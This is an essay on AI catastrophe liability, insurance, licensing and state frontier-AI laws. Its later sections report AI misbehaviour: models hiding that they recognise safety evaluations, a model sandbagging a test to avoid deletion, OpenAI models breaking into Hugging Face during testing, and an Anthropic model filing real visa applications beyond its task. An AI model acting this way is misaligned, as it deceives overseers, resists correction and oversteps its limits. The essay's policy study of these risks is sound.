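Private insurers would not sell anything close to $200 billion of cover, so most of it would have to come from elsewhere. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for frequent smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for catastrophes. This would pay victims, but developers would share only one another's smaller losses and would have little financial reason to worry about a rival's catastrophe. Charging a flat price for the reinsurance would not change that. Trout similarly criticizes the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which relies mainly on a fixed tax per barrel, and says that such funds make sense only alongside strict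 regulation.

### Making rivals pay what one developer cannot

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that if a leading developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, estimated from measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring their rivals, sharing safety tools and agreeing on common standards.

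In the main version of the proposal, rivals would pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. That company would still have as much to lose as it does now, so having rivals cover the remaining losses would not make it less careful. Friedman also considers asking rivals to pay sooner, to save a company whose safety research is especially valuable. The company could repay the money as a loan, but its shareholders might keep investments they would otherwise have lost in the disaster.

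The formula for riskiness could also require two developers with the same computing power and revenue to pay the same share, even if one had much better safeguards. Friedman hopes that developers would take more care in order to owe a smaller share, but under such a formula they could lower it only by reducing their computing power or revenue.

A mutual insurer, which belongs to its policyholders, would collect money from developers before an accident. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) gives the example of the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged building in brick and spread methods of fire prevention. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes a mutual for leading AI developers that would enforce safety standards, have members review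 one another's incidents and pool their safety research. The paper observes that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

Trout's earlier work explains why developers might agree to join a mutual. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so it should cost them less than ordinary insurance. If they refused, the government could threaten to make insurers form a pool and charge developers more. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members.

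The liability rule would affect how a mutual used that expertise. Under negligence, courts often judge a company against normal practice in its industry. A mutual that covered every leading developer could therefore reduce claims by keeping normal safety practices lax, and might avoid research showing how much safer its members could be. Strict liability would remove this incentive, because members would have to pay for harm they caused even if they had followed normal practice.

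### How much rivals would have to lose

A developer has more reason to watch its rivals if it could lose more from their accidents, but larger shared losses also make it more likely that one catastrophe will bankrupt the whole group. Suppose the firm with $100 billion that might do $1 trillion of harm has four equally risky rivals, each with $200 billion. Suppose also that the rivals can see how careful the firm is and can persuade or pay it to take more care with little effort or expense. The five companies would then together choose the level of care that suited their combined losses. The table uses the same illustrative formula as before, with sums in billions of dollars.

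| Arrangement | What the rivals could lose together | Spending on care | Chance of accident | Paid to victims | Rivals after the accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 2.2 | 3.2% | 100 | Unharmed |
| Mutual with a $2 billion policy | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1% | 102 | Barely affected |
| Shared liability, at most $50 billion each | 200 | 4.5 | 1.8% | 300 | $150 billion left each |
| Shared liability without a limit | 800 | 8.5 | 1.1% | 900 | All bankrupt |

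Unlimited sharing produces nearly efficient care, but an accident would bankrupt all five developers at once. A government might then rescue them, and expecting a rescue would give them less reason to monitor one another. The Price-Anderson Act avoids this danger by limiting what each owner pays and spreading the payments over several years. A limit for AI developers could work the same way, although it would leave victims with less.

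Trout's minimum policy of $2 billion would not endanger anyone, but the mutual would have to rely on its power to set conditions, backed by a law barring developers from operating without insurance.

The table also assumes that rivals could see what the firm was doing. Reactor owners could open their plants to each other fairly easily because most sold electricity in separate territories when they set up their institute. AI developers compete directly, and an engineer who inspects a rival's safeguards may learn how that rival trains its models.

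Competitors can insure one another through a mutual. Friedman notes that many of the largest American law firms do so, and shipowners' mutuals cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. But an AI developer might lose more by revealing its methods than a shipowner would by letting an inspector look at a ship's engines. The mutual could reduce that risk by using permanent inspectors who work only for it, rather than borrowing engineers who later return to a competitor.

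Each rival would also prefer to let the others pay for monitoring. In the unlimited version, raising the firm's care to the efficient level would save each rival about $4.3 billion on average, whether or not that rival had helped pay for the monitoring. A mutual solves this by charging every member for a shared team of inspectors.

Money from outside the industry could protect victims without bankrupting rival developers. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens. The money would already be there after an accident, but keeping it available would be expensive. If investors wanted 5% a year on top of their expected losses, $900 billion of bonds would cost developers an extra $45 billion a year.

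### Charging for the risk before training

Trout proposes that the government charge a fee for each large training run and, in return, promise to cover uninsurable harm. A public agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do. Experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each kind is in a regular survey, perhaps once a year.

The survey would reward honesty with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. If the experts expect 20% of the group to put a risk at one in 1,000, and 30% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is, so each person should expect their honest answer to be the one that beats the group's predictions. This works only if people believe most of the others are honest too.

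Developers would still have a strong reason to understate the danger. If halving the estimated risk would save a developer $5 billion in fees, a small bonus would not persuade it to tell the truth. Trout suggests paying much larger bonuses or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Most of those surveyed would be independent experts, and the government would fine developers for colluding. But a developer whose answers affected only its rivals' fees might exaggerate the danger to raise those fees.

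Trout recommends basing the fee on how much computing power developers use, adjusted for how efficiently they use it. This could repeat the flaw in the nuclear fees. Suppose five developers train similar models, and experts estimate that each model has, on average, a 2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Each developer pays $20 billion. If one developer cuts its own risk from 2% to 1%, the average falls to 1.8% and its fee falls by $2 billion, although its precautions reduce society's expected losses by $10 billion. The fee would discourage unnecessary training runs, but it would give developers enough incentive to take care only if experts assessed each one separately.

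Another gap is that once a developer had paid the fee for a training run, the government would cover the uninsurable harm however carelessly the developer used the model. Carelessness might raise its next fee, but a second charge at release, based on the safeguards then in place, would give it a more immediate reason to be careful.

The fee's great advantage is that it would work even if nobody could collect compensation afterwards. Insurers, including a mutual, would charge nothing for the risk of a disaster that left nobody to make a claim, and the rival firms in Friedman's proposal would never have to pay for one.

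A fee also works when it is too large to pay. No court could collect near-miss damages of $110 trillion, the charge for a one-in-1,000 chance of human extinction, but a developer that could not pay a fee of that size would not be allowed to train the model. The fee would then act as a ban, which would work only if the government trusted the survey enough to enforce it.

Trout would spend the fees on public programmes such as safety research, so the government would pay victims of disasters that society survives from taxes or borrowing. Developers would choose research projects to support, and the government would add more to those with many supporters. To set a project's total funding, a formula would add up the square roots of the contributions and square the result. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If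 one developer gave $4 million alone, the government would add nothing. This rewards research that several developers find useful, although they could abuse it by secretly agreeing to fund one another's projects.

### When safety cooperation looks like a cartel

Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what cooperation on safety the law allows, and fear of a lawsuit may discourage developers from working together even if they would win. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive the usual test, in which a court weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but would add an explicit exemption to the law to remove doubt.

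The risk depends on what developers share or agree to do. A report on how a model escaped its safeguards helps other developers fix the same fault, and it need not reveal prices or release dates. An agreement to delay new models until they pass a common test could prevent a disaster, but it could also protect the leading companies from a faster competitor.

If the law required developers to insure and a mutual were the only insurer, its members could keep new rivals out of the market by refusing to cover them or by setting standards that only large companies could afford to meet. A broad antitrust exemption would make this easier.

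Government supervision could limit that power. An article in Lawfare recommends the model of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American securities firms govern themselves under binding rules that the government can approve or change. An AI mutual could likewise be required to get official approval for its safety standards, and a developer it refused to insure could appeal to a regulator. The mutual's inspectors could report dangerous faults to every member while keeping each company's methods and plans secret.

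## When must rules applied before deployment take the place of liability?

A regulator can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model even if the company owns nothing, so rules before deployment avoid the main weakness of liability. But regulators may know less than the companies they oversee, and liability often works well when a company can pay. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, proposed choosing between the two based on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

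### Four tests that disagree about AI

The difference in knowledge between developers and regulators mostly favours liability. In one of Shavell's examples, someone cutting down a tree knows far better than any official whether it might hit the neighbour's garage. An AI developer knows how it trained a model, which test results worried its staff and what another month of work would cost. A regulator would have to learn all this to write a sensible rule, whereas a court applying strict liability needs to know only whether the developer caused the harm and how large the harm was.

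Regulators know some things that developers don't. A government may have secret intelligence about groups trying to build biological weapons. An agency that collected incident reports from every developer might notice a fault that each had seen only once.

Developers may also be overconfident. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that the companies most eager to release AI systems may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Suppose five developers build systems that each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but their estimates range from 0.1% to 3%. The threat of damages will have the least effect on the developer that estimates 0.1%, so the most overconfident company is likely to release first. A rule applied before deployment would bind all five regardless of their estimates.

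Developers' limited ability to pay is a reason to prefer rules to liability. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability gives a developer with less than $1 trillion no reason to choose a release that risks a $1 trillion accident over a more profitable one that risks a $5 trillion accident, because either accident would bankrupt it. A regulator could forbid the more dangerous release.

The chance of a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace to particular companies than the effects of climate change, which seems right for a drug trial that injures 100 people. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI model helped the thief. No one could sue after human extinction, and interference in an election may not injure anyone in a way that courts recognise.

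Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone has been harmed, while inspectors must also check firms that would never have had an accident. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* suggests that lawsuits are therefore better suited to very unlikely events, but that regulation is better when companies are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. An AI catastrophe could be both very unlikely and too large for the responsible company to pay for.

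Whether rules applied before deployment are worth their cost depends on the size of the harm they could prevent. An agency that costs $1 billion a year is worth having if it cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than a tenth of a percentage point. But inspecting every shop that uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions would probably cost more than the harm it prevented.

### How wrong a regulator can afford to be

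A regulator with poor information can still do better than liability if the firm is judgment-proof enough. In the running example, an AI system might do $1 trillion of harm, and efficient care costs $9 billion. Under strict liability alone, the firm with $100 billion spends $2.2 billion on care, and care and expected harm together cost society about $34 billion.

Suppose a regulator underestimates the danger and requires only $4 billion of care. The risk falls from 3.2% to 2%, and the total cost to society falls to $24 billion. If it instead requires $30 billion, more than three times the right amount, the total cost is about $33 billion, still slightly less than under liability alone. The table shows the regulator's margin for error with firms of different sizes, in billions of dollars.

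| Firm's assets | Care under strict liability alone | Required care that would reduce the total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Anything up to 99 |
| 100 | 2.2 | Between 2.2 and 30.6 |
| 250 | 4 | Between 4 and 19 |
| 500 | 6.1 | Between 6.1 and 13.1 |
| 1,000 | 9 | None |

If a firm understands the risk and can pay for all the harm an accident would cause, liability already leads it to take the right amount of care, and a stricter rule can only waste money. A regulator needs to know less to set a rule that works better than liability when the firm is poorer.

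The table assumes that the firm always deploys its system. But a $30 billion requirement would stop it from releasing a model worth $25 billion, even though society would have gained $6 billion from that model with the right amount of care. Excessive rules therefore cause losses even when they work better than liability.

### Why rules and liability usually work better together

A regulator that cannot tell dangerous firms from safer ones has to set the same standard for all of them. Shavell studied this problem in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In its numerical example, each person might cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and only that person knows how much.

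If the regulator relies on a rule alone, the best one makes everybody spend $86.12 on care. That is right for someone who might do $55,000 of harm, but too much for people who might do less and too little for people who might do more. Liability can correct part of this error. People who might do a lot of harm will spend more than the rule requires because they fear a lawsuit, so the regulator can relax the rule for everyone else.

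The rule can be looser when liability works better. If everyone has $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time, the best rule drops to requiring $70 of spending, and it affects only people who might do less than about $13,000 of harm. If everyone has $70,000 and victims sue 65% of the time, the best rule requires $76. If everyone has $60,000 and victims sue 50% of the time, liability is too weak to make anyone spend more than the rule requires, and the best rule goes back up to $86.12.

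This last case matters most for a judgment-proof AI developer. Liability leads the firm with $100 billion to spend $2.2 billion on care, but any sensible rule for a trillion-dollar danger would require more, so liability would add nothing to the firm's care. It would still give victims the firm's $100 billion and make the firm slightly less willing to deploy a system that earned little.

Shavell assumed that everyone had the same assets, but AI developers range from start-ups to Alphabet. If a regulator relaxed a rule because the richest developers were already careful, the poorest would do only what the relaxed rule required. A lighter rule for companies that prove they can pay would make more sense, as long as the harm was small enough for them to pay in full.

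*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives a different reason for combining rules with liability, which applies even to firms that can pay for all the harm they cause. A firm facing a negligence claim may not know how much care the court will require. An earlier version (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) used genetic engineering as an example of a technology so new that nobody could be sure what courts would require, and the same is true of advanced AI today.

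Suppose a firm with $1 trillion thinks a court is equally likely to require $8 billion or $10 billion of care. It will spend $10 billion, more than the efficient $9 billion, because doing so removes any chance of losing the case. If it instead thinks the court is equally likely to require nothing or $18 billion, spending $18 billion to be safe is too expensive, so it spends about $6.1 billion and accepts the chance of losing. A rule requiring $9 billion of care would correct this underspending.

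Like Shavell, Kolstad and colleagues concluded that a rule used alongside liability should be less strict than one used alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later showed that the argument needs one mild extra assumption. But if no court would ever hold the firm liable for a harm, as with human extinction, the rule must require the full amount of care by itself.

Liability can also fall short when damages do not fully make up for an injury, as when someone dies. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that, for accidents victims can help to avoid, combining liability with regulation can be best in such cases. If courts award $1 million for a death that safety agencies value at $13.7 million, a rule can require precautions that the smaller sum would not justify.

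Rules can also make firms look for dangers that liability gives them reasons to ignore. If the law required a developer to investigate a risk and share the results with an independent inspector, the developer could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant.

### Should obeying the rules excuse a firm?

American courts usually treat compliance with safety rules as evidence that a firm took reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. Breaking a rule counts heavily against the firm. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary standards matter, because courts ask whether a company followed reasonable practice, not just whether it did what its competitors did.

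A legislature could go further and shield from liability any developer that obeyed the rules. Suppose a regulator mistakenly required $4 billion of care when $9 billion was efficient. A firm that could pay for a trillion-dollar accident would still spend $9 billion under strict liability. With that shield, it would spend only $4 billion, and the risk of an accident would double to 2%.

The same protection would not change how much the firm with $100 billion spends on care, because the rule requires more than the firm would spend under liability alone. But victims of an accident would lose the $100 billion they could have collected. Protection from liability therefore reduces safety most when a firm can pay for all the harm it causes, but it leaves victims worse off even when the firm can't.

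Protecting firms from liability may be justified when the fear of lawsuits would stop them from releasing a product that benefits many people who do not pay for it, such as a free tool for medical research. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, obeying safety standards should sometimes eliminate liability and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

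Exempting developers from liability if they follow the rules requires standards good enough to replace the incentive that liability provides. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that this protection would freeze AI safety practices at the level the rules required, while researchers still understand the subject poorly. Reducing the penalty for developers who comply seems safer than ending their liability, because they would still have some reason to do more than the rules require.

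### Why fines run into the same limit

A fine after a catastrophe gives a firm no more reason to prevent it if damages would already take everything the firm has. If a firm with $100 billion in assets causes a trillion-dollar accident, a $50 billion fine only gives the government a claim on money that victims need.

A fine for breaking a rule works better if regulators impose it before anyone is harmed, because the firm still has its money. But the fine can't take more than the firm owns. In the running example, a rule requires the firm to spend $9 billion. Obeying it costs about $10 billion including expected damages, while ignoring it costs $5.3 billion. Even a fine that took everything the firm owned would make it obey only if inspectors caught at least about one violation in 20.

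Poorer firms are harder to deter. Suppose a start-up with $1 billion could earn another $5 billion by skipping required tests and releasing a model before its rivals, and officials would catch it half the time. Even if the fine took everything, the start-up would end up with $3 billion on average, compared with $1 billion if it ran the tests.

Van der Merwe and colleagues mention criminal penalties for the worst violations. The threat of prison could make executives more careful even if their company could not pay damages, but prosecutors would have to prove that particular people were guilty. They also could not prosecute anyone after a disaster that destroyed the courts.

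Rules for uninsurable harm therefore have to either prevent the dangerous act or collect money before it happens. A regulator can require a developer to get permission, inspect its work and order it to stop. None of these powers depends on what the developer could pay after an accident.

Requiring firms to put up money in advance can discourage deployments that are not worth their risk. A firm with $100 billion that obeys the $9 billion rule will deploy whenever it expects to gain more than about $10 billion, even though its deployment still costs society $19 billion. An advance fee of $9 billion would make up the difference. But like Trout's proposed fee for training runs, it would depend on an estimate of the danger, whereas Shavell notes that a court can usually measure the harm afterwards.

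### How a licence would work

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a licensing system as one in which companies must ask regulators for permission before certain activities, such as developing or deploying especially dangerous AI systems. An ordinary safety rule leaves officials to find violations. A licence makes the developer show that its plans are acceptable before it can go ahead. One possible system would have six steps:

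1. The law defines which projects need a licence, perhaps by the computing power they use or by abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. Companies with harmless products do not apply.
2. Before training a model, the developer submits a plan. It explains how it will keep the model secure, what it will test and which results would make it stop. It also proves its ability to pay damages.
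3. Inspectors check the developer's computers, staff and safeguards. The agency then grants permission, refuses it or adds conditions.
4. The developer tests the model at agreed points during training and reports the results. It pauses if the model shows a dangerous ability that its safeguards were not designed to control.
5. Before release, independent testers examine the model. The agency decides whether the developer may offer it to a few selected customers, to the public or as a download.
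6. After release, the developer reports incidents and asks for new permission before making major changes. The agency can order it to withdraw the model.

The developer needs permission before training because a model can do harm before anyone releases it. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined an AI-written computer worm escaping from a company's test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face on their own during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A licence that covered only public release would not have applied to that testing.

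Regulators should be strictest about downloadable models, because nobody can recall copies that people already have. An agency could approve a model for use on the developer's own computers, where it can still be withdrawn, but refuse permission to release it for download.

American drug regulation already combines licensing with liability. Kolstad and colleagues note that manufacturers must test a new drug before the Food and Drug Administration will license it, and can still face product liability claims afterwards. But an AI model, unlike a drug, might behave differently because it is being tested.

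### When a safe-looking test means little

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, recognised safety evaluations 80% of the time in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but revealed this in only 2.3% of interactions. It also reports that the model's predecessor recognised evaluations less often (72%) but revealed this more often (11%). IAPS also describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

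When a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere, though recognition does not prove that it will behave badly. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models that do not recognise it. If no model recognises the test, only about 1% of those that pass are dangerous. If dangerous models recognise it 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do, about 8% of those that pass are dangerous, which is not much lower than the 10% the regulator would expect without the test.

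Monitoring a model after release may not fully make up for weak testing before release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. It also mentioned a recent incident in which a model misbehaved during AISI's own testing.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside testers need access to a model's internal workings, which might reveal that the model has recognised a test even when its written output does not mention it. Without such access, governments may soon struggle to check developers' claims that their systems will stay under control. A licence could require developers to give this access, but testers would also need enough time to use it. Some told Axios that they now get far less time to study a model before release, and the cost of computing limits what they can do.

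Misleading tests weaken liability too, because developers and insurers use the same tests to decide how careful to be. But a regulator that distrusts a test can limit what the model can access, for example by keeping it away from power grids even if the model passes.

### The case against relying on regulators

Weil argues that government agencies understand advanced AI less well than the companies building it, and that even skilled regulators will make some rules too strict and others too lax. He thinks developers facing liability would probably adopt clearly worthwhile precautions without being required to. That is plausible when they could pay for the harm. But the firm with $100 billion in the running example spends only $2.2 billion on care, even though much more would be worthwhile, so a regulator could improve on its choice without unusual insight.

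Weil's objection is stronger when nobody yet knows which precautions will work. A rule can make every developer adopt an established safety method, but it does little to make them invent a better one. Strict liability rewards a developer for reducing the risk in any way it can find. Weil also argues that no set of rules short of a worldwide ban on models above a certain level could guarantee the safety of AI systems of unlimited ability.

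Rules may also change too slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that courts can adapt better in some respects, since they judge each case on its own facts. But lawsuits can take years or even decades to reach judgment, and most end in settlements that create no new law. A regulator with the power to change its testing requirements quickly could respond sooner than a legislature or a court.

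Another danger is capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator. Van der Merwe and colleagues think many courts in different states are harder to influence than one central agency. Ramakrishnan adds that many leading independent testing organisations rely on AI companies for access to models and employ former staff of those companies, who may still own shares in them. Such testers may hesitate to criticise a company that could deny them access. A licensing law could reduce this problem by guaranteeing testers access and barring them from owning shares in the companies they examine, though it would also shrink an already small pool of experts.

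Reviewing a model before deployment also delays its benefits. If a model would bring society $50 billion of benefits a year, and a three-month review loses three months of them, the review costs $12.5 billion. It is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by more than 1.25 percentage points. Ramakrishnan notes that even a model with dangerous hacking abilities might help defenders find weaknesses more than it helps attackers exploit them. Weil blames strict rules for almost entirely stifling the growth of American nuclear power, although its safety record is comparable to that of wind and solar.

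These are good reasons to require licences only for the few systems that could cause uninsurable harm, but weaker reasons to leave those systems to liability. Liability has its own problems with knowledge, delay and influence, and victims cannot collect enough after the harm.

### Centrepiece or gap-filler?

Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that if they had to choose between tort law and regulation for advanced AI, they would probably choose regulation. They thought tort law could not make a company careful enough about harms that would cost more than the company had, but that it could fill the gap until Congress or an agency acted and then support the new rules.

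Weil replied that tort law should be the main policy, with others covering what it misses, because developers impose risks on other people without paying for them and liability makes them pay. For uninsurable harm, he relies on near-miss damages and on insurance requirements that rise with a model's capabilities. He wants legislatures to set these rules in advance, because he accepts that courts may develop them too slowly.

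The insurance requirement makes the disagreement smaller than it sounds. Weil calls it a bit of a hybrid between liability and regulation. It is close to a licence, except that insurers, or investors willing to put up the money, decide whether a system can be deployed, instead of officials. That helps if they know more than officials do, but neither insurers nor investors would lose anything extra if the disaster also destroyed the courts.

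Besides catastrophes that give no warning, foreign developers and governments, Weil concedes that liability cannot deal well with:

- safety research that benefits every developer, which he would support with prizes and public money
- election interference and false information, which rarely give anyone a legal claim
- theft of models by foreign states, which companies may be unable to prevent without government help
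- published research or models that help rivals catch up and push the leading developers to take more risks.

For the last of these, Weil gives the example of Meta releasing a model that helps Chinese developers, which leads OpenAI to rush and cause an accident. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable, so he thinks direct regulation of openly released models may be justified.

Ramakrishnan has moved towards regulation. In September 2024, he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared, and that governments should build on tort law instead. By 2026, he thought those abilities were emerging and that relying mainly on penalties after harm was becoming untenable. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to give independent parties the power to check that they do.

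Weil's position is strongest when developers can pay damages or can expect many near misses. Van der Merwe and colleagues are right about catastrophes that exceed a company's assets and give little warning. The table applies this to harms of different sizes.

| Size of harm | Example | What liability still does | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the firm's assets | A company with $100 billion causes $1 billion of damage | Compensates victims and gives the firm a strong reason to take care, if victims can trace the harm and sue | Records and incident reports that help victims prove their claims, and rules for harms that courts do not recognise |
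| Beyond its assets but within insurance | A start-up with $50 million causes $400 million of damage | Creates the claims that insurers must pay, which gives them a reason to check the firm | Compulsory insurance, and basic safety rules for care that insurers cannot observe |
| Beyond insurance, with courts still working | An AI system does $1 trillion of damage | Takes what the firm has, but adds little or no care beyond a good rule. Near-miss damages may help beforehand | Licences, inspections and stop orders for safety, and pooled or state money for victims |
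| Beyond the courts | Human extinction or the collapse of the legal system | Nothing afterwards. Near-miss damages help only if smaller accidents come first | Permission before training and release, at the full standard of care, with stop orders and possibly fees in advance |

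## Do current AI laws make developers able to pay, or make them get permission first?

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires developers to hold insurance, post a bond or keep minimum assets to cover harm their models might cause. Developers also do not need approval before releasing a general-purpose model, although the EU can make them withdraw one.

Three American states have passed laws on the most advanced models. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also starts to apply that month, but does not require developers to have a safety framework or an audit until 2028. The table compares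 these laws with federal policy, the EU's rules and California's rules for driverless cars.

| Law or policy | Must the company prove it can pay? | Can officials stop a system before it does harm? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | No, but large developers must file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
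| Illinois, SB 315 | No | No, but large developers must file a disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| US federal policy | No | No approval needed, but six companies have agreed to hire auditors | None specific to AI models |
| EU, revised Product Liability Directive | No | No | None, but damages have no overall cap |
| EU, AI Act (general-purpose models) | No | No approval needed, but the European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
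| California, driverless-car testing | Yes, $5 million | Yes, by refusing or suspending a permit | Not compared |

Legislators can require the developer of an AI product both to be able to pay for harm and to get permission first, as California does with driverless cars. Before testing one on public roads, a company needs a permit and must show that it has $5 million in insurance, a bond or its own funds. Because $5 million is less than half the official value of one life, the permit probably does more for safety than the financial requirement. The state suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

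### What the three states require

The state laws cover "frontier models", which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

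The developer sets its own standard. If it promises in its framework not to release a model that fails a certain test, releasing that model breaks the law. But the laws do not specify how hard the test must be, and the developer can make it easier if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model, but it can do so at the moment of release, which leaves outsiders no chance to object beforehand.

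Every three months, large developers must normally send officials a summary of any catastrophic risks found in the developers' own use of their models, including unreleased ones. However, the laws do not let officials halt that use if a summary alarms them.

New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither law lets officials reject a complete statement because the model is dangerous. The fee is the developer's share of the cost of running the scheme, so unlike Trout's proposed fee for training runs, it doesn't rise with the danger.

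Without a new law, New York could learn more about developers' ability to pay. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act. The department can decide what else a disclosure statement must contain, so it could probably ask each developer how much insurance it holds. Requiring a minimum amount of insurance would probably take a new law.

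Illinois adds a yearly independent audit starting in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. These rules address part of Ramakrishnan's concern about testers who own shares in the companies they examine, but the developer still chooses the auditor. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework and met its other duties under that part of the law, so a company with a weak framework could pass. A company that failed the audit could keep its models on the market.

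The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. That leaves out the companies most likely to be judgment-proof, including start-ups that have raised billions of dollars but have little revenue yet. New York originally defined large developers by their computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

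Few small companies can afford to train a frontier model today, but California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future. The revenue test does count affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot escape it by putting its model in a small subsidiary.

### Fines worth minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $127,000 a minute. At that rate, the maximum fine for a first violation equals eight minutes of revenue, and the $3 million maximum for a later one equals 24 minutes. The penalty for operating in New York or Illinois without a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, which is less than half a second of revenue.

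If a company of this size broke its own framework to release a model early, and the release raised its revenue by 1%, the extra revenue would cover a $1 million fine in about 13 hours.

The state can impose these fines before a catastrophe, while the developer still has its money, but the maximum is far less than the developer could pay. For a developer that only just qualifies as large, the $1 million maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue.

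Legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to the current $1 million and $3 million. Even $30 million would have been about four hours of Anthropic's revenue.

The published frameworks may influence developers more than the fines do. Insurers, investors, and people harmed by a company can compare what it promised with what it did. All three laws preserve existing rights to sue, so following a framework does not protect a developer from ordinary claims. But victims cannot sue for a violation of the New York or Illinois law itself.

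### Stronger powers that did not survive

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended Act no longer contains this ban. An earlier State Senate text defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, involving certain weapons or crimes.

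In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which included a similar ban. According to the law firm Steptoe, proposals that preceded SB 53 would also have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems.

Under either ban, the developer would still have made the first judgment about whether the risk was reasonable, so neither would have worked like a licence. But New York's ban would have made a reckless release illegal even if nobody had yet been hurt. Under the present law, the same release is illegal only if it violates the developer's own framework or one of the disclosure duties.

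### Near misses that developers need not report

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Most types of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Many near misses therefore go unreported. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents in almost the same words, so their laws would probably not have required a report either. OpenAI did notify the EU, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

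Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes another incident that seems to fall below the state thresholds. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. Nobody processed them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

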